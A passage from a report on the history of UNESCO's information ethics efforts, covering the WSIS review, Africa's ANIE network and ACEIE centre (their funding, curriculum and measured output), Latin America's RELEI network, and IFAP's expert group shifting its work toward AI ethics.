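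Participants in the WSIS review were meanwhile rewriting the summit's text on ethics. ITU's *Draft WSIS+10 Vision* includes changes and comments from a first reading in February 2014. According to its cover note, the original Geneva texts remained valid until the UN General Assembly decided otherwise. The hardest argument in the final negotiations that June was over the text on the media. UNESCO reports that participants accepted its compromise wording after long negotiations and could then adopt all the texts by consensus, including the one on ethics.

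That result suggests that governments did not object to every international statement on information ethics, since they could agree on general wording for an existing line of work. Agreement on media freedom was harder, which gives some support to the view that governments would have struggled to agree on any part of a code that dealt with speech.

Souter treats the lack of agreement almost as an advantage, calling Action Line C10 a valuable space for exploring ideas "without the need to agree a common view". Capurro and Britz had recommended something similar in 2010, describing information ethics as an open space for reflection, free from the immediate pressure of making decisions. UNESCO had come close to the kind of discussion they preferred to a code. There is no sign that their argument persuaded the governments, which had more practical reasons for keeping the discussion open.

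UNESCO published the finished study in 2015 as *Keystones to Foster Inclusive Knowledge Societies*. It also held a conference that year, CONNECTing the Dots, which UNESCO (2015) says helped set out options for its future work on internet issues. Member states drew on both when they adopted the idea of "internet universality" at the 2015 General Conference. According to RealKM's *UNESCO advances knowledge societies at its 38th General Conference*, this means the internet should be based on human rights, open, accessible to all and governed with the participation of many different groups.

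Governments agreed on four broad principles for the internet four years after they failed to adopt the Code. The principles are much less specific than even the 2007 draft. An internet provider could support all four without changing its prices or its handling of customers' data. In 2021 the Conference adopted a much more detailed recommendation on ethics, but it covered only artificial intelligence.

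## What the regional networks and the expert group did

While governments argued about UNESCO's texts, academics were setting up networks to study and teach information ethics. The best documented is the Africa Network for Information Ethics (ANIE), which scholars founded after a conference in Tshwane, South Africa, in 2007. From 2012 it had a base at the University of Pretoria, the African Centre of Excellence for Information Ethics (ACEIE). IFAP also had its own international group of experts, the IEWG. Most accounts of these bodies come from people who founded or ran them, so they are good evidence of which events took place but much weaker evidence of what was achieved.

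### How the African network began

In October 2004 the International Center for Information Ethics, an academic network led by Rafael Capurro, held a symposium in Karlsruhe, Germany, on the internet and cultural differences. The Volkswagen Foundation sponsored it, and about fifty scholars took part. Capurro and Britz recall that only two were Africans, both living abroad. But Capurro (2007) names three in *Information Ethics for and from Africa*: Willy Jackson from Cameroon and Issiaka Mandé from Burkina Faso, who both lived in Paris, and Johannes Britz from South Africa. Britz may have left himself out of the later count.

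The number was low because the organisers did not know many African scholars, who often had trouble getting travel money and visas. Few African scholars also worked on information ethics. Capurro searched for African publications on the subject and found only a limited number.

The Tshwane conference of February 2007 was meant to change this. The South African Department of Communications paid for it, UNESCO gave its patronage, and Capurro's network organised it with the University of Pretoria and two American universities. Capurro and Britz report that more than 90 scholars from over 20 countries attended, while Capurro (2010), in *Information Ethics in Africa*, reports about 80 academics and policymakers.

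UNESCO also used the conference to get African views on its Code. One of its officials, Boyan Radoykov, introduced the proposal, and every discussion group was asked to consider it from an African perspective. This makes it more likely that the African comments in the 2007 draft came from Tshwane.

The participants adopted the Tshwane Declaration on the last day. It calls for more African research on information ethics and a larger role for African scholars in international debate. Its six principles include affordable access to information for all groups, policies based on human rights and social justice, and the protection of indigenous knowledge. The declaration does not mention the Code or call for any global text.

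The Tshwane Declaration defines information ethics as a "field of critical reflection" on moral values and practices in producing, storing and sharing knowledge. The same phrase appears in the 2010 version of the Code, so the drafters may have taken it from the declaration. If so, a regional meeting influenced the wording of UNESCO's text, though in a small way.

In his opening lecture, Capurro distinguished information ethics *for* Africa from information ethics *from* Africa. The first deals with the problems digital technology raises on the continent, such as unequal access to knowledge, and the second with what African philosophy can contribute. His main example was ubuntu, which the philosopher Mogobe Ramose describes as principles of sharing and caring for one another. Capurro asked what privacy means in a society that believes people become human through other people. He wanted a dialogue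 between African and other traditions rather than a separate African ethics.

### The e-government workshop and later conferences

In February 2009 ANIE's founders held a workshop at Magaliesburg, near Pretoria, on the ethics of e-government, the use of digital technology to provide public services. People from 14 African countries attended, many of them officials from communications or information ministries. UNESCO, the South African government and the software company SAP sponsored it. SAP had a commercial interest in e-government, and its staff presented examples of it at the workshop. UNESCO was less directly involved, and Capurro gave the opening and closing remarks on its behalf.

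The workshop's academic committee recommended that officials give lower priority to any e-government project they could not link fairly directly to a development goal. The committee also advised governments to start with existing ways of sharing information, such as radio and storytelling. This was sensible because an online-only service excludes people without a connection, who are often the ones who need help most.

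Another recommendation was a single clearinghouse to collect advice and case studies on e-government for the whole continent. Bester and Bothma describe this proposal in *Chronological discussion of ANIE events 2007–2012* but do not report that anyone set up the clearinghouse. Coetzee Bester, who directed ACEIE, would have had every reason to mention it if someone had.

ANIE held further conferences in Gaborone in 2010, Pretoria in 2012, Kampala in 2014 and Pretoria again in 2017. The 2010 conference was about teaching, and the 2012 conference was about social media. The 2017 conference had 12 discussion sessions on subjects from biometrics to food and health.

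Some of the 2017 discussions show why the same principle can have different implications in different regions. In the session on infrastructure, participants suggested exploring Free Basics, a Facebook service that lets people use selected websites without data charges. Favouring some websites conflicts with the equal treatment of content that the Strasbourg meeting called for in 2007, but limited access may be much better than none for someone who cannot afford any other connection. Participants in the session on net neutrality held a wide range of opinions, and the report of ANIE's conference contains no conclusion on the question.

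### Who paid for the work

The South African government appears to have been the main funder. The University of Pretoria and the Department of Communications began negotiating in 2009 and agreed in 2011 on a three-year budget of 7.4 million rand, then about one million US dollars. They signed the agreement to create ACEIE that December, and the university's senate formally established the centre in May 2012.

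According to the African Centre of Excellence for Information Ethics' *2015 Annual Report*, the government then agreed to pay 2 million rand a year for 2015 to 2017. This was about a fifth less per year than under the first agreement, before adjusting for inflation. The two sides did not sign the renewal until January 2016, almost ten months into its first year. In 2015 the centre had a director, four researchers and two office assistants.

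The money probably influenced what the centre did. Six of its nine objectives for 2015 to 2017 refer to the funding department's own digital strategy or its pilot districts in South Africa. These six include training officials and working with schools and local communities, which are reasonable aims but quite different from building a continental research network.

UNESCO's support was less regular. Bester, in *An overview of the IFAP South Africa programme for Information Ethics 2020–2025*, lists funding or other support from UNESCO in 2011, 2014, 2015 and 2018, but gives no amounts. In July 2015 UNESCO signed its own agreement with the university for a programme on "digital wellness", meaning the safe and responsible use of technology. The centre wrote manuals and activity books for teachers, pupils and parents, and held workshops in South Africa and Kenya.

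Bester does not list IFAP separately as a funder. IFAP was connected with ACEIE mainly through people and administration. The centre served as IFAP's secretariat in South Africa, and Bester chaired the national IFAP committee and was a member of the IEWG. The universities mainly contributed staff, who organised the conferences and wrote much of the teaching material.

The government agreement ended in March 2018. Bester described the years up to 2019 as a phase of preparation and research, and planned a second phase of practical projects for 2020 to 2025. The projects included linking rural schools, supporting people with hearing disabilities, and improving access to information for communities near a large radio telescope. He warned that the speed of the work would depend on staff and money.

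The University of Pretoria now describes the centre as coordinating research and teaching in one department, with digital wellness workshops among its "small projects". The archive of ACEIE and ANIE publications covers 2007 to 2019. The work therefore seems to have shrunk, most likely because the government money ended, although neither Bester nor the university gives this reason.

### The teaching programme

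The teaching programme was ANIE's most ambitious project. Speakers at the Gaborone conference in 2010 reported that African universities taught only parts of information ethics, mostly within library and information science. In 2011, participants at workshops in Pretoria and Milwaukee drew up a preliminary curriculum, and at least 12 universities received it.

ACEIE later replaced the idea of a single curriculum with a framework that each university could adapt. Bester and Malan (2016), in *Information ethics in Africa*, explain that government officials, information workers and the general public needed training too. Degrees also varied between countries. The developers discussed the framework with future users while developing it, partly because they wanted decisions to rest on consensus, in line with ubuntu.

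The undergraduate part has five units:

- an introduction to information ethics and ethical reasoning, which students take first
- philosophy and critical thinking
- human rights, and the media and information laws of the student's own country
- African values, problems and opportunities
- the application of all this to a particular subject or job

A trainee journalist, for instance, might study her country's media law in the third unit and use it in the fifth to decide whether to publish leaked medical records. The law might allow publication, but she would still have to consider the patients' privacy. The framework recommends that postgraduates study the same subjects in more depth and take an additional module on research methods.

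Universities may reorder or combine the units, offer them as short courses or build them into existing degrees. They should cover all the themes, but the framework sets no number of hours. This makes the framework easy to adopt, but it is hard to say whether a university has adopted it, because a few lectures and a full course could both count.

It is unclear how widely universities taught information ethics. Capurro's *Information Ethics in Africa* (2014) lists 18 universities that were due to report at a workshop before the 2012 conference. Pretoria is the clearest case of actual teaching, since Capurro also lists a case study of second-year teaching there. For Kenyatta University in Kenya and the University of KwaZulu-Natal, he lists articles on bringing the subject into the curriculum.

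Bester and Malan acknowledge that in 2016 no university offered information ethics as a separate programme. They do not name the universities that taught the five units or say how many students took them. They expected later feedback to show how the courses affected students.

### What the numbers show

The International Centre for Information Ethics' *African Chapter* reports over 600 ANIE participants in 25 countries. Bester counts more than 110 educational and government institutions in 24 African countries, more than 130 workshops and conferences, and 13 books. These are the network's own figures, and they come without a definition of "participant", so someone who attended one workshop may count the same as someone who taught the subject for years.

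Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. The centre's 2015 report lists 19 participating countries, including Germany and the United States, but a University of Pretoria page on the centre's achievements gives 19 *African* countries and 80 institutions. The page may refer to a slightly different date, or its writer may have overlooked the two countries outside Africa. Nine of the 13 books are probably the parts of the digital wellness toolkit, which are mainly manuals and activity books rather than research.

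Even so, the centre was very active for its size. Africa had hardly any organised work on information ethics before 2007, but ten years later it had regular conferences, teaching materials and a group of scholars who knew each other's work. The *Africa Reader on Information Ethics*, the collection that followed the Tshwane conference, has 38 chapters, many by African authors. This was real progress on the problem that Capurro and Britz had noticed in Karlsruhe.

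There is much less evidence that the work changed policy or conduct. The University of Pretoria's page says the centre met its objective of developing the curriculum at 12 universities, on the grounds that this was the "focal point" of its activities. That shows the staff focused on the curriculum, but it doesn't show whether the universities taught it. The page also repeats the objective for policy advice but reports no results. There appears to be no outside evaluation of ANIE or ACEIE, and their own accounts do not identify any law, government policy or company practice that changed because of their work.

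The most candid assessment of IFAP comes from a session at ANIE's 2017 conference. Participants thought the programme was still fit for purpose but was "suffering from image and funding". They complained that many projects ran in isolation and that UNESCO did not hear about what governments and individuals were doing. They also wanted UNESCO to be clearer about money. These are the views of one discussion group, but its members supported the programme and had little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

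Latin America followed a similar path, but with less recorded output. After the Santo Domingo conference of 2006, academics created an online portal on ethics in cyberspace. Two years later, they founded a research network, the Red Latinoamericana de Ética de la Información (RELEI), which Capurro also helped to start. Capurro and Britz mention RELEI only briefly and do not describe a centre, a teaching programme or government funding. The comparison suggests that ANIE's much larger output owed a great deal to South African government funding, though RELEI may have done work that they do not mention.

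### IFAP's expert group and its turn to artificial intelligence

The IEWG is one of IFAP's six working groups. It was active by October 2013, when it was involved in an experts' meeting in Riga where Capurro presented ANIE's work. UNESCO's *Information Ethics Working Group (IEWG)*, a page with entries up to 2023, lists 15 members. The chair was Yves Poullet, the Belgian lawyer who had co-written the general report for the 2007 Strasbourg conference. Most of the others were academics, but the group also included a Qatari diplomat and the head of Jamaica's broadcasting regulator. Bester and the Moroccan professor Fatima Roumate were the only members based in Africa.

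Individual members wrote most of the group's papers, so the papers do not show what the group thought collectively. The page lists ten publications from 2020 to 2023, on subjects such as disinformation, self-driving cars and the response to COVID-19. Six have artificial intelligence (AI) in their titles. The group held a conference on the ethics of COVID-19 apps in November 2020, but by 2022 its meetings were mainly about how to put UNESCO's new text on AI into practice.

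That text was the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the General Conference adopted on 24 November 2021. An ad hoc group of experts drafted it under a mandate from UNESCO. UNESCO says the IEWG "brought its expertise" to the text, but it is not clear what the IEWG proposed or whether the drafters accepted it. The IEWG later held a discussion of the Recommendation in Brussels in April 2022, helped run free online lectures on implementing it, and organised a workshop on generative AI at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in 2023.

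UNESCO's social and human sciences sector, which deals with bioethics and the ethics of science, probably took the lead within the organization. IFAP belongs to a different sector, communication and information. The evidence is indirect. ITU's *WSIS+20 Review Action Lines*, a presentation for the summit's twenty-year review, lists milestones for Action Line C10 that include UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science, its texts on bioethics and genetic data, and the 2021 Recommendation, but not IFAP, ANIE or the Code.

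UNESCO gave the Recommendation's drafters a formal mandate, whereas the Code came out of regional meetings, an informal working group and IFAP's council. The Recommendation was also one of UNESCO's established types of text, so governments had a good idea of what adopting it would involve.

The Recommendation's subject probably also helped get it adopted by all 193 member states. By 2021 many governments were already working on AI. In the United States alone, 346 bills between 2015 and 2022 had at least one provision on it, according to the same presentation. The Code, by contrast, had covered almost everything people do with information, including journalism, and few governments had seen an urgent need for it.

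### Whether the work continues

The IEWG was still active in 2025. That February it held an event on AI and accessibility with another IFAP working group, according to ITU's *Harnessing digital public goods and fostering digital cooperation* (2025). IFAP also involved the IEWG in preparing a workshop in July, though none of the listed speakers represented it. Information ethics remains one of IFAP's six priorities in its 2023–2029 plan.

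The group's work in 2026 is less clear. *UNESCO IFAP focuses on digital inclusion* (Digital Watch, 2026) reports that UNESCO asked member states to nominate people for the working groups at a meeting in May for IFAP's 25th anniversary year. This suggests that UNESCO intends to keep the groups going, possibly with new members. UNESCO also scheduled its own 45-minute session on Action Line C10 that July, according to *WSIS Action Line C10 Ethical dimensions of the Information Society* (ITU, 2026), but this does not show that the IEWG took part.

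The position of the African bodies is less certain, and there is no clear evidence that ANIE or ACEIE was active under its own name in 2025 or 2026. ACEIE still had a page on the University of Pretoria's website in 2024, listing a few projects. ANIE had depended on ACEIE to coordinate its work since 2012, and its last well-documented conference was in 2017. Some of ANIE's work may continue in the African chapter of the International Centre for Information Ethics, which presents itself as part of the same tradition. The chapter is led by Bester and Hellen Agnes Amunga, a Kenyan scholar who spoke at ANIE's 2012 conference.
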